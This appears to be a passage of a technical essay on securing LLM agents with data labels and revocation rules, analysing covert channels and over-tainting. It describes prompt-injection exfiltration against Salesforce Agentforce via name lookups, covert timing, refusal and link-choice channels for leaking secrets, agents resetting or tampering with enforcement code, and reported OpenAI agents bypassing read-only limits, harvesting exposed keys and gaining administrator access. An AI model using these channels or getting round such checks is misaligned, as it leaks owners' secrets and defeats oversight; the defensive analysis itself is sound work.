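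*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) bases a design for agents on this point. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, conventional code decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter carries it out if allowed. According to the paper's theorem, if the deciding code is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action, then no series of model outputs can cause an action that the code denies. The design checks the labels on each message, so it is not a revocation rule, but the theorem covers any rule that conventional code can evaluate, including s ⊑ c(a). The theorem comes close to restating its own assumptions, and the paper reports no experiments. Still, the theorem shows that an owner who relies on such a rule has to examine the code around the model and can ignore the model's motives.

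The theorem covers what the system does, not what the model writes. Bhattarai and Vu note that a model can still suggest a forbidden action. An exposed agent that can still answer its user might urge the user to forward the spreadsheet to an outside address. The answer itself isn't a leak, because the user is entitled to read the spreadsheet, but the proof doesn't cover what the user does next.

### What the combined trigger guarantees

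The part of the proof about events after exposure fails under the combined trigger, because an agent that has read a secret but nothing untrusted can still send an email whose text depends on x.

A weaker guarantee still holds against an attacker who can only plant text. The planted text cannot influence any message the agent sends while it has the secret, regardless of which it reads first.

That leaves out leaks caused by the agent's own mistakes or by an aim the model acquired in training. Such an aim is not an input, so it never carries an untrusted label and cannot set off the trigger. An employee could also get past the rule by planting instructions in a trusted internal document. An owner who chooses the combined trigger so that the agent can do more work is therefore relying on the model to behave well whenever it handles trusted data.

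### Four premises

The proof for the secret-only trigger assumes that:

1. Every piece of secret data carries a secret label when it enters the context.
2. Every action that outsiders can observe is on the list of outward actions.
3. Taint follows the data into memory, files, sub-agents and later sessions.
4. The agent cannot change its own label, the ceilings or the code that enforces them.

Goguen and Meseguer divide security work into four stages: finding out what a community needs to protect, writing that down as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They write that only the proof is purely mathematical. An engineer can test parts of all four premises of the revocation argument, but labelling secrets and listing outward actions also require judgements about the organisation that can't be made by testing.

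### Secrets without labels

A developer pastes a database password into meeting notes and saves them in a folder labelled public. Months later, an agent opens the notes to look up a date. The software computes s = public ⊔ public = public, so the agent can still email anyone. The software has worked as designed, but the proof no longer applies, because a different password would have given the agent a different context while it still had its full right to act.

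Exposed credentials of this kind are common enough that agents search for them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI searched the open web for API keys and used them to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site. One key was on an obscure GitHub page. The statistics were meant for the public, so the agents obtained no sensitive records. But the case poses a problem for labels, because software that labels data by its source would mark the key as public, like the page it came from. If such a key opened a private service, the agent might fetch confidential records with its ordinary web tool, and the software might then label them as web content.

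Labels can also be correct for each item but wrong for the collection. A company might give any caller one employee's extension number but not the whole directory. The join of a thousand public labels is still public, so an agent that has gathered every number keeps its right to send them. Goguen and Meseguer call this the aggregation problem and leave it out of their approach.

Microsoft's ratchet treats unlabelled data as public by default. Treating it as secret would have caught the password, but many agents would then lose the right to take outward actions as soon as they opened their first file. A scanner that looks for passwords could raise the label of individual files, but it would recognise keys in a standard format more readily than a password made of ordinary words. Raising a label because of a file's content can also reveal something about that content.

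Engineers can check that every tool attaches a label to its results and that the software withholds any result without one. They can also search public folders for known key formats. But deciding whether a customer's complaint or an early merger plan is secret takes someone who knows the business, and no test will find the documents that this person overlooked.

### Actions missing from the list

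Goguen and Meseguer assume that their function *out* captures everything the system shows its users. They note that users can presumably get information in other ways, which they do not try to describe. For an agent, the list of outward actions determines what counts as visible, so the proof does not cover an action missing from that list, even if anyone can see its effects.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to have read-only access to the internet posted thousands of messages on a public German programming wiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the incident and treated it as misalignment, not as a conventional security breach.

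If a revocation rule classes web access as reading, an agent that has read secret data can still use the web. Classing only posts and uploads as outward actions would not be enough, because even a plain page request may leave a public trace. Nolan describes a university whose public statistics page recorded requests that a researcher linked to the same agents. Those requests put the agents' search queries, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could see.

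Salesforce's experience shows how a list can grow after each attack and still be incomplete. Its product Agentforce provides agents that work with a business's customer records. After researchers reported a leak in 2025, Salesforce released patches to stop the agents' output from reaching untrusted web addresses, according to a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The next year, researchers at the security firm Zenity got data out by another route. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how they put hidden instructions into a public web form whose entries become customer records. When an agent later processed one of these records, the instructions could make it query company names and deal sizes and send them out through name lookups, the same route that `ping` had opened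 in Claude Code. The lookups evaded Salesforce's control on web addresses. Salesforce completed its fix on August 18, and Zenity published the attack in September.

That agent had read both a stranger's text and private customer data, so either trigger would have revoked its outward actions. The leak would still have happened if the designer had left name lookups off the list of those actions. Poireault's account of the attack includes the agent's ability to show links or images to the user. A designer might well have classed that as internal, since the user is allowed to read the records, and overlooked that displaying a link or an image can make a computer contact the outside world.

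Treating every tool as outward by default at least covers the tools nobody has classified. Engineers can also remove the agent's direct network connection, send every call through one checkpoint, and watch the traffic while an exposed agent tries each remaining tool. If any message gets out, the list contains a mistake. Seeing no message is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the routes the engineers thought to watch. Someone still has to know who can open the shared folder and whether the company publishes statistics about its web traffic.

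### Taint that has to outlast the session

The proof assumes that the two contexts start out identical. This is reasonable for an agent that begins each session with only the user's request, but many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions. If the agent wrote part of a secret into that memory during an earlier session, the two contexts already differ at the first step.

Microsoft's tutorial on its ratchet ends with a call to `state.reset()`, which puts `data_sensitivity` back to public for the next user. Consider what happens if a developer adds a lasting memory and leaves the rest unchanged:

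1. In Monday's session the agent reads a confidential report, and the value rises to confidential.
2. The agent saves a note that revenue will miss the forecast. The sample policy has no rule about memory, so it allows this.
3. The session ends, and the reset returns the value to public.
4. On Tuesday the software loads the note into a new context. Nothing reports a classification, so the value stays at public.
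5. The agent emails a supplier and mentions the shortfall. The policy allows the email.

The same policy would have refused the email on Monday. The tutorial's agent has no lasting memory, so the reset does no harm there. A developer who adds lasting memory creates the leak, probably without touching the security code.

Storing a label with each note would fix this. When the agent writes a note, the software labels it with the current value of s, and when a later session loads the note, the update line s ← s ⊔ ℓ(note) restores the taint. On Tuesday, s would rise to confidential before the agent could write its email. But if the software loads the whole memory at the start of every session, a single secret note will block the agent's outward actions from then on, much as one classified job could make ADEPT-50's new dictionary top secret. A designer can avoid this by keeping secret notes in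 a separate memory that the agent opens only when a task needs it. The software can also refuse to save anything after exposure, but then the agent learns nothing from its confidential work.

Bhattarai and Vu describe a version of the problem that involves several users. A research group shares one agent, which learns a crystallographer's preferred methods and records them in a common "playbook" to help it do later tasks better. No one asked it to store a secret, but when a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the agent may answer from the playbook and reveal unpublished work. They propose letting the agent write to a memory only if that memory is at least as restricted as the data, and denying writes by default when users share the memory.

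Taint can also lapse within a session. In one of Bhattarai and Vu's sample policies, an agent needs the user's confirmation to read confidential resources if its most recent input was untrusted. The agent could open a stranger's email, then a trusted calendar, and no longer need confirmation, even though the email is still in its context. The high-water mark avoids this because it depends on everything the agent has read so far.

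Labels must also pass between agents and their sub-agents. If an agent that has read the salary spreadsheet puts the figures into a sub-agent's instructions, the sub-agent must start with its parent's label. When the sub-agent reports back, the parent's label must expand to include the sub-agent's. Treating a sub-agent's instructions as untrusted, as Databricks advises for Omnigent, does not record that they contain a secret. Files need stored labels too, like those in the shell that Kim and colleagues built. A company that trains a model on transcripts of its agents' sessions may also put secrets into the model itself, where labels cannot track them.

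An engineer who knows where a system stores data can test much of this. They can, for example, plant a unique made-up phrase as the secret, run a session that reads it, and search the contexts of sub-agents and later sessions for the phrase. If it turns up under a public label, the system has lost the taint. The search will miss paraphrases, however, and agents' memories consist largely of them.

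### Control of the labels and the enforcement code

A check can pass every time and still protect nothing if something changes the labels first. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory made this point about the Bell–LaPadula model in *Reasoning About Security Models*, using a deliberately absurd example he called System Z. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest possible level and then grants the request. Everyone can read everything, yet every state of the system meets the model's definition of security because no one is ever reading above their level or writing below it.

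An equally absurd revocation rule would set s back to public just before each email. The condition s ⊑ c(a) would hold at every check, so an auditor who looked only at the checks would find no violation. The auditor also has to confirm that every change to s leaves it at least as restrictive as before. McLean concludes more generally that a definition of security has to cover how a system changes as well as the states it passes through.

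Some defenders of Bell–LaPadula replied that the model implicitly forbids changes of level. McLean answered that it doesn't, and that a model that did would be too restrictive to be practical. So someone must have the power to change labels. Goguen and Meseguer give a policy in which a single security officer is the only user whose commands can alter the table of rights. The equivalent for an agent is that nothing the model writes may lower s or raise a ceiling, although the agent can always raise s by reading something secret.

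Microsoft's ratchet blocks direct attempts to lower the value, but the same object has a `reset()` method that lowers it, which is needed when a session ends. If an agent's tool runs Python code in the same process as the policy, the agent might be able to call `reset()` itself. The state should therefore be kept in a separate process that the agent's tools cannot reach.

A capable agent may be able to tamper with even a separate process. OpenAI agents under test gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Someone with administrator rights over a machine can usually replace the programs on it, including one that enforces a revocation rule.

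Engineers can check this premise more thoroughly than the others because it concerns code they control. Bhattarai and Vu list the parts they would have to trust: a parser for the model's proposals, the policy engine, the software that assigns and checks labels, the adapters that run the tools, and a log that nobody can rewrite. Goguen and Meseguer add that, besides a proof about the design, someone must show that the code implements the design, down to the handling of interrupts and memory. That is feasible for a small amount of code. Judging how strong an attacker the isolation must withstand is harder, because the attacker may be the agent itself, and isolation that held against one model may not hold against its successor.

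## Covert channels that remain after revocation

Even if the labels and the enforcement code are protected, information can leak through anything the code does not check. An exposed agent can still read and calculate, which takes time and computing power. An outsider who can measure either may learn something about the secret, even if the agent takes no forbidden action. A path that carries information but was not meant for communication is called a covert channel. Other covert channels open earlier, when the software decides whether to revoke the agent's right to act.

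### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but it might also pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Leaks are harder to notice than ordinary faults because they usually leave no sign, whereas a calculation error gives the customer wrong results to complain about.

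An operating system can block the obvious leaks, which go through files and messages. Lampson described subtler leaks, including one through the program's bill and one through its effect on the machine's speed. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can hide data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. Other users' activity adds noise, but a suitable code still gets the message through, however slowly, unless the first program has no effect at all on the second program's speed.

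Both have counterparts in agents. Suppose a support agent handles tickets one after another and must read a secret record for one of them. The software blocks its outward actions for the rest of that session, but the next customer in the queue can measure how long the session lasted. If the agent spends two minutes on a clean record and ten on a disputed one, that customer can tell from the wait which it was. The next session starts with s at public, so the rule does not block the reply. The company could close this channel by making every session the same length, but short jobs would then take longer. A client who pays by the amount of text the agent processes also learns something from the invoice. The proof for the secret-only trigger covers neither case, because it assumes that outsiders see only the agent's actions.

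Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A secret-only trigger comes close to total isolation for actions that someone has classed as outward, but the agent still shares a machine, a model and a queue with other people's work.

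Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. He put shared storage in a separate category and called the bill a legitimate channel. Later writers widened the term and divided covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, directly or indirectly, such as whether a file is locked. In a timing channel, one program changes how quickly the system responds to another. The support agent uses a timing channel when it changes the response time for the next customer.

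### How much a channel can carry

Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. An outsider who sees which of k options an agent chose learns at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 2 for four, and 4 for sixteen. A single choice between two options can therefore reveal whether a patient has a particular disease. Conveying a random 128-bit key takes 128 such choices, or 64 choices among four options. An attacker may need fewer, because each leaked bit halves the number of possible keys. After 88 bits, about a trillion (2⁴⁰) keys remain, few enough for the attacker to try them all if they can test keys without anyone noticing.

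The best-known limits on covert channel capacity come from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense used to grade secure computers. The Criteria were first published in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985 (Gligor, 1993, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*). They class a channel as high-capacity if it carries more than 100 bits per second. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as it normally displayed text. A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Where possible, administrators should be able to log the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

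These limits mean very different things for a key and for a large file:

| Rate | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Time to leak a one-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 1 bit per second | 2 minutes | 250 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2,500 years |

A channel just slow enough to be acceptable under the Criteria could therefore leak a key within minutes. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and propose an additional measure, the "small message criterion". The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks at a high, continuous rate. An agent that reads both a password and a customer database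 belongs in both groups. Size is also a poor guide to sensitivity, since the name of a takeover target may be the only sensitive word in a gigabyte of documents.

### When revocation depends on what the data says

The proof for the secret-only trigger holds only if the data's label does not depend on the secret. Suppose the software labels a personnel record secret only when a scanner finds a disciplinary case in it. An outside recruiter asks the agent to confirm an employee's dates of employment. The agent replies if the record is clean but loses its right to reply if it contains a disciplinary case, so the recruiter can guess from the agent's silence that there is one.

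Omnigent's combined trigger has a leak of this kind, because Sinha and colleagues do not count an empty internal search as touching private data. Consider a customer who wants to know whether the company is planning a product recall:

1. The agent reads the customer's ticket, which asks whether an internal document about a recall exists. The state becomes (public, untrusted).
2. The agent searches the internal documents.
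3. If it finds nothing, the state stays at (public, untrusted), and the agent may email the customer that there is no such document.
4. If it finds one, the state becomes (secret, untrusted), the software refuses the email, and the customer hears nothing.

A reply gives the customer a definite answer. Silence is also evidence, but weaker, because the agent might have failed for some other reason. Repeated searches leak more, but the leak grows slowly within one session. If an agent runs up to n searches and sends an email after each one that finds nothing, it must stop at the first document it finds, so the customer receives between zero and n emails. These n + 1 possible outcomes carry at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 3 bits for seven searches. Seven tickets in seven separate sessions could carry 7 bits. Sinha and colleagues do not test this case, but it follows from the policy they describe.

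Switching to the secret-only trigger would not help if empty searches stayed exempt, because an agent whose search found nothing would still be unexposed and free to report that. To close the channel, the software has to label every search result, even an empty one, by the collection searched. In the notation of the revocation rule, ℓ(m) must depend on where the agent looked and not on what m contains. The secret-only trigger would then silence the agent after every search of the internal documents, and the customer would see the same thing whether or not the search found anything.

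Without the exemption, a support agent could no longer answer a customer after an unsuccessful internal search, even for a routine question. Sinha and colleagues included it to avoid blocking such sessions. A company could avoid some of these blocks by moving documents whose existence is no secret, such as published help pages, into a separate collection with a public label.

### What a refusal reveals

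An agent can also learn something when the software refuses to let it read a file. If it asks for an employee's disciplinary file and receives the error "permission denied" instead of "not found", it learns that the file exists. Because it has read no secret data, its state is still public, and it can email what it has learned to anyone.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) is named after a sequence in which an agent attempts a forbidden action, learns from the refusal, and passes the information on through a later call that looks harmless. Chinaei classes this as a storage channel because the agent's context stores the refusal. One refusal carries a single bit, but n requests can carry up to n bits, enough to map which of n files a company has and protects. Chinaei also cites research in which agents worked out from blocked actions alone that someone was monitoring them, which suggests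 that models can learn from refusals in this way.

Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of the agent's tool calls, their results and refusals. When ARM refuses a call, it links the refusal to the agent's next call, and it blocks any call that such a link leads to. The link shows only possible influence, because nobody can see whether the refusal affected what the model wrote next.

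The evaluation consists of three scenarios that Chinaei built by hand, only one of which concerns refusals. In that one, the software refuses to let an agent read a protected system file, and the agent then tries to email someone that the file exists. ARM blocked the email, but a simpler checker, which looked only at whether an argument could be traced to the session's earlier history, let it through. The other two scenarios involve untrusted data that reaches an email through another tool or inside one field of a contact record. ARM blocked both, and the simpler checker missed both.

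Chinaei designed each scenario around a feature that the simpler checker lacks and did not run a benchmark with leading models. The results therefore show that the mechanism works as intended on one example of a refusal leak, but not how often real agents leak information this way or how much legitimate work ARM would block. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal, and can miss information that the agent passes on several steps later.

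ARM is not a revocation rule, and the secret-only trigger would close this channel only if refusals also carried labels. If a refusal takes the label of the file it protects, s rises to secret and the agent can no longer tell any outsider about the refusal. The message "not found" would need the same label, or the difference between silence and a reply would reveal whether the file exists. Omnigent leaks information through the same difference. But if both messages carried the label, a single mistaken request would block all the agent's outward actions. An attacker could plant text that makes a support agent ask for a protected file, after which it could not answer its customer.

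A simpler fix is to return the same message, "not available", after the same delay, whether a file is missing or forbidden. The message then reveals nothing about the file and needs no secret label. But users who mistype a file name would get the same unhelpful reply as users who lack permission. The secret-only trigger doesn't need this fix after exposure, because although an exposed agent may learn a lot from further refusals, it has no outward action it could use to pass that information on.

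### Which pages an agent visits

An agent that researches a question on the web chooses which links to follow, and the owner of each site sees the requests that site receives. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a site's owner can learn from those choices alone. Its system, SNOOP, offers a visiting agent links on different topics, records which one it follows, and then offers a narrower set. A language model reconstructs the user's question from the agent's path. The agent never sends any private text, and choosing the most relevant link is what a good research agent should do.

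In a preliminary test with four links, the observer correctly identified what the agent was looking for in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. With sixteen links, accuracy fell to 50%. If every topic is equally likely and wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other links, a four-way choice leaked about 1.6 of a possible 2 bits, while a sixteen-way choice leaked only about 1 of a possible 4. Each four-way choice took 6.4 seconds, so the channel leaked about a quarter of a bit per second. That rate is acceptable under the US Criteria, but high enough to call for logging.

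The main experiment used four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with three language models. The agents worked on 500 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and 378 conversation turns from TREC iKAT, a research dataset that lists personal facts for each of its 26 user personas. Liang and colleagues scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the true answers the attacker finds) into a number between 0 and 1. With about six link choices per question, SNOOP scored 0.89 on the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 on the facts in the users' profiles.

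A control run supports the explanation that the agents' choices carried the information. On Codex with GPT-5.5, the researchers replaced the real choices with random ones, and F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.1. The averages exclude sessions in which the agent produced no usable path (6% of sessions on Stack Exchange and 17% on iKAT). Counting these as zero would lower the 0.89 to roughly 0.84. A larger limitation is that the researchers placed their links on pages that agents had visited early in trial runs. The scores therefore measure what a site's owner can learn from an agent that visits, not how many agents would visit. Results also varied by subject, from 0.93 for finance questions to 0.63 for technology questions.

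Liang and colleagues then added four existing defences, one at a time. Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted, Firewalls filters what goes into and out of tools, Task Shield checks that each tool call serves the user's task, and Fides is the information-flow control system built by Costa and colleagues. None of them lowered the F1 scores by more than 0.03. The researchers also planted instructions telling the agents to send private data outright. The complete secret leaked in only 0.38% of those trials, so agents that almost never obey such instructions can still reveal a good deal while doing their assigned tasks.

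The Fides result does not show that a revocation rule would fail. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question confidential and checked outgoing calls against that label, but the attack still obtained a usable path in 92% of Stack Exchange trials. Their configuration must therefore have allowed many web requests from agents that held confidential data, and a secret-only trigger would have refused all of those requests.

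That protection would prevent a research agent from doing any web research if its question were labeled secret, because the question is in the context from the first step. Labeling the question public would let the agent visit any page, but the channel would stay fully open even though the question is the secret here. The strict rule is more useful when the secret arrives later. An agent that researches a public question and then opens a private file has already made its visits, so they reveal nothing about the file. But its owner has to put all the web research first.

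Liang and colleagues propose a different defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. The software downloads everything that a page links to, regardless of the user's question. The agent then chooses among the local copies, so no site can see the choice. When the agent needs other pages, the software mixes the agent's requests with randomly chosen ones and sends them in batches, in random order. This cut F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 on Stack Exchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 on profiles. The software downloaded 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages as before, and the models processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text.

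The drop in F1 came almost entirely from precision, which fell from 0.87 to 0.29 on the Stack Exchange questions, while recall only fell from 0.92 to 0.91. The attacker still had nearly all the right answers but could no longer tell them from the wrong ones. Guessing every topic on offer would also give high recall, so an F1 of 0.39 doesn't show how many bits still leak. Downloading every link completely hides the agent's choice among those links, but its later requests still depend on what it is looking for, and only the random requests around them conceal that.

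The download step also fits a strict revocation rule. An agent could download a fixed set of pages while its context is still public, then read the private data and choose among the copies. The agent could use only pages chosen in advance, but the owner would have the full guarantee for the private data.

### Padding, batching, fixed formats and budgets

Some agents must take external actions after reading secret data, and their owners can only narrow the remaining channels. In one method, which Lampson called masking, the customer decides in advance what each channel will carry, such as the amount of the bill. The system then makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding meaningless activity. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channels' capacity as a less demanding alternative.

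In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas to agents in an operating system design, which they have not tested in experiments. They list four ways an agent can still signal: when it acts, how long its output is, whether it acts at all, and which of several acceptable wordings it picks. Batching releases messages only at fixed times, which hides when the agent wrote them. Padding extends every message to a standard size, which hides its original length. Fixed formats replace free text with a short list of permitted values.

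Suppose an exposed agent may send one of four standard status messages, all of the same length, on the hour. With silence as a fifth option, it can convey at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits an hour, so a 128-bit key would take at least 56 hours to leak. If the software sends a standard message whenever the agent sends nothing, the agent can't signal by staying silent, and the limit falls to 2 bits an hour. The drawback for the agent's owner is that the agent can't report anything the four messages don't cover.

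Such measures slowed older systems. Gligor reports that blurring a computer's clock, so that programs could not time one another precisely, slowed one system by 5 to 6%. Dummy processes could remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity but slowed the whole machine. Delays slowed systems much less when designers placed them on rare error messages, because ordinary programs seldom had to wait. An agent's software could delay its refusals for the same reason.

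*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that inspects an agent's outgoing messages and removes places where data could be hidden. With every measure switched on, it closed all the text channels in Metere's own tests, though an attacker might find others. The default settings, which avoid altering legitimate messages, removed about 60% of the capacity on average. Sending messages at a constant pace closed the timing channel, while rounding the sending times left about a fifth of it open. A constant pace delays every message, so Metere makes it optional.

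Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. This requires that the agent may still send. Under the secret-only trigger, an agent that has read secret data may not, so it cannot leak what it has read this way.

Metere's program also gives each destination a capacity budget, an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. It estimates how many bits a message could conceal, deducts them from the allowance, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. At 10 bits a day, a one-gigabyte file would take about two million years to steal, but a 128-bit key would take only 13 days. Unless the owner also limits the total, an attacker with several addresses could be faster, because each address has its own allowance.

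The risk to a key depends on the total number of bits leaked over its lifetime. An owner who replaces the key every week limits the leak to 70 bits, which leaves 2⁵⁸ possible keys. For one-bit facts, such as whether a patient has a disease, no amount of leakage is safe. Owners can protect keys more simply by keeping them out of the agent's context. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, a separate gateway stores the passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent can log in to a service without holding them and cannot leak them through a covert channel.

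## Over-tainting and more precise labels

A key that stays out of the agent's context doesn't taint the agent, so the agent keeps its right to act. But some tasks require the agent to read other secrets, and a revocation rule then blocks its harmless messages along with dangerous ones. Over-tainting means marking data or an agent as tainted when no secret influenced it. More precise labels can reduce over-tainting, but the most permissive methods only estimate which inputs influenced an output, and the estimates are sometimes wrong.

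### Correct labels that block useful work

After an agent has read the salary spreadsheet, a manager asks it to email the salaries to the company's auditors, and the software refuses. The refusal may be a nuisance, but the label is correct because the message would contain secret data, so a more precise label would not help. Someone with the authority to release the salaries would have to do so.

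The manager then asks for the lunch invitation. The agent writes "Lunch on Friday at noon", and would have written the same whatever the salaries were. If the software refuses this message too, it is over-tainting, and a more precise label would let the invitation out without revealing anything about the salaries. A message can leak a secret only if a different secret would have changed the message, and nobody can tell whether it would have from the message alone.

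### Why language models make it severe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a transformer, the usual design for these models, information moves between token positions only through an operation called attention. Each position takes a weighted average over the earlier ones, and the weights may be tiny but are normally not zero. Any token may therefore influence any later one, so the safe default is to give every output the strictest label in the context. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "taint explosion".

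Over-tainting builds up over a session, much as ADEPT-50's labels drifted upward. Labels can also spread between agents that work together.

For a single call to a model, the default is usually right. Xu and colleagues studied calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the pieces of data inserted into prompts did not reach the output. But programmers had chosen all the inserted data for the call to use. An agent's context also keeps data left over from earlier steps, so the share of irrelevant data is probably higher in a long session.

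### One secret file among ten

Suppose a folder holds ten files about a building project, each twenty paragraphs long. Nine are public. The tenth, the budget, is secret because one paragraph gives the highest price the company would pay a supplier. A user asks an agent to read the folder and email that supplier the delivery dates, which are in one of the public files. How much becomes secret depends on what the software attaches labels to:

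| One label for each | What is secret after the agent has read the folder | What can still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Everything the agent does for the rest of the session | Nothing |
| Command | The output of any command that opened the budget | The saved output of earlier commands that opened only public files |
| File | The budget | The nine public files, unchanged |
| Passage | One paragraph out of 200 | The nine public files and the rest of the budget |

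When each command gets one label, as in the shell that Kim and colleagues built, the outcome depends on how the agent reads the folder. One command that prints all ten files produces a single secret output. If the agent instead reads each file with a separate command and opens the budget last, it gets nine public outputs and one secret output.

Labels per passage are the most precise, but they take the most work because someone has to mark the right paragraph. They are also easier to get wrong. If only the paragraph with the secret price is marked, and the rest of the budget gives the total and every other cost, the supplier can work out the price by subtraction.

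Even with finer labels, the agent can't send the email that the user asked for. The model would write it with all 200 paragraphs in its context, so the email's label would be the join of 199 public labels and one secret label, which is secret. The software could forward the original schedule without involving the model, or it could keep the budget out of the context. Otherwise it needs a way to determine which paragraphs the email depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists choosing the right size of label and tracking labels through a model as unsolved problems.

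### Running the model again without the secret

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, pass on only the labels of inputs that the answer needs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer from all the documents.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and sets aside every document whose label does not fit under it.
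3. It measures how much less probable the original answer becomes when the model has only the remaining documents.
4. If the drop is within a set tolerance, the model writes a new answer from those documents. The software discards the original and gives the new answer the less restrictive label.

In the building example, the software would set aside the budget, find that the delivery dates are just as probable without it, and have the model write the email again. If the estimate in step 3 is wrong, the new email may be worse, but it cannot contain the secret price, because the model no longer has it. This holds even if one of the documents contains planted instructions. Costa and colleagues note that their system could use this method, though they left it out for simplicity.

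Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. In an artificial set of 128 documents containing personal details, each question came with fourteen documents, and the method had to find every smallest combination that would answer it. It found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. When asked which documents they had used, the smaller model answered correctly for 2% of the questions and the larger for 13%. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions about news articles, and the smaller model found it in about 57% of those cases. But in about 23% of the cases where it loosened a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed.

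The last test used 40 hand-written conversations with an agent, half of which allowed a less restrictive label. The method found that label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The news and agent tests labelled sources as trusted or untrusted, so only the artificial documents resembled secrets. An attacker can add distracting material to keep the label strict and the agent blocked.

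In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener estimates which parts of the history matter for the next step before the agent acts. The screener is either a second language model acting as a judge or a small neural network that uses attention scores. The software joins the labels of those parts and masks everything with a more restrictive label than the result before the agent chooses its next action. If the action breaks the policy, the software asks the user to confirm it. A screening error can spoil the task but cannot put a masked secret into a message.

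The main test of RTBAS used 629 prompt injection cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. One other attack got past the labels because it was in text the user had written, which counted as trusted. Without attacks, the agent completed 10% fewer tasks with the judge and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. In tasks based on the messaging program Slack, which often require acting on the contents of an untrusted website, completion fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the screener. The software skipped forbidden actions in these runs, so completion would have fallen less if a user could have approved some of them.

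To test secrecy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases about payments, flights and shopping. A system that always asked for confirmation asked needlessly in 30% of them, compared with 8% for the judge and 16% for the attention screener. Both screeners failed to ask in 11% of cases where they should have. When this happens, no data leaks, but the agent lacks data it needs, such as a card number for a booking. The sample is small, so 8% is three cases and 11% is four. The screeners also roughly doubled the running time on banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the judge.

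Both methods keep removed secrets out of the text of a released message, but they give up strict non-interference because the choice of label can depend on the secret. Suppose the supplier asks whether the project is on schedule, and a public plan says that it is. If a secret memo agrees, the model's first answer is "yes", which is just as probable without the memo, so the software drops the memo and sends the answer. If the memo says that the project is three months late, the first answer is "no", which is improbable given only the public plan, so the software keeps the secret label and refuses to send the email. The supplier can learn up to one bit per question from the silence. RTBAS has the same weakness because its screener reads the unmasked history before deciding what to mask.

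### Measuring the strength of influence

Labels could instead record how much information an output carries about each input, an approach that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "soft" labels. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), from Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University, computes this amount. It slightly shifts the numbers the model uses to represent a passage and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In a hiring example, an applicant's CV contained an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else.

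For random shifts with variance τ in each direction, the measure is:

GIF = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

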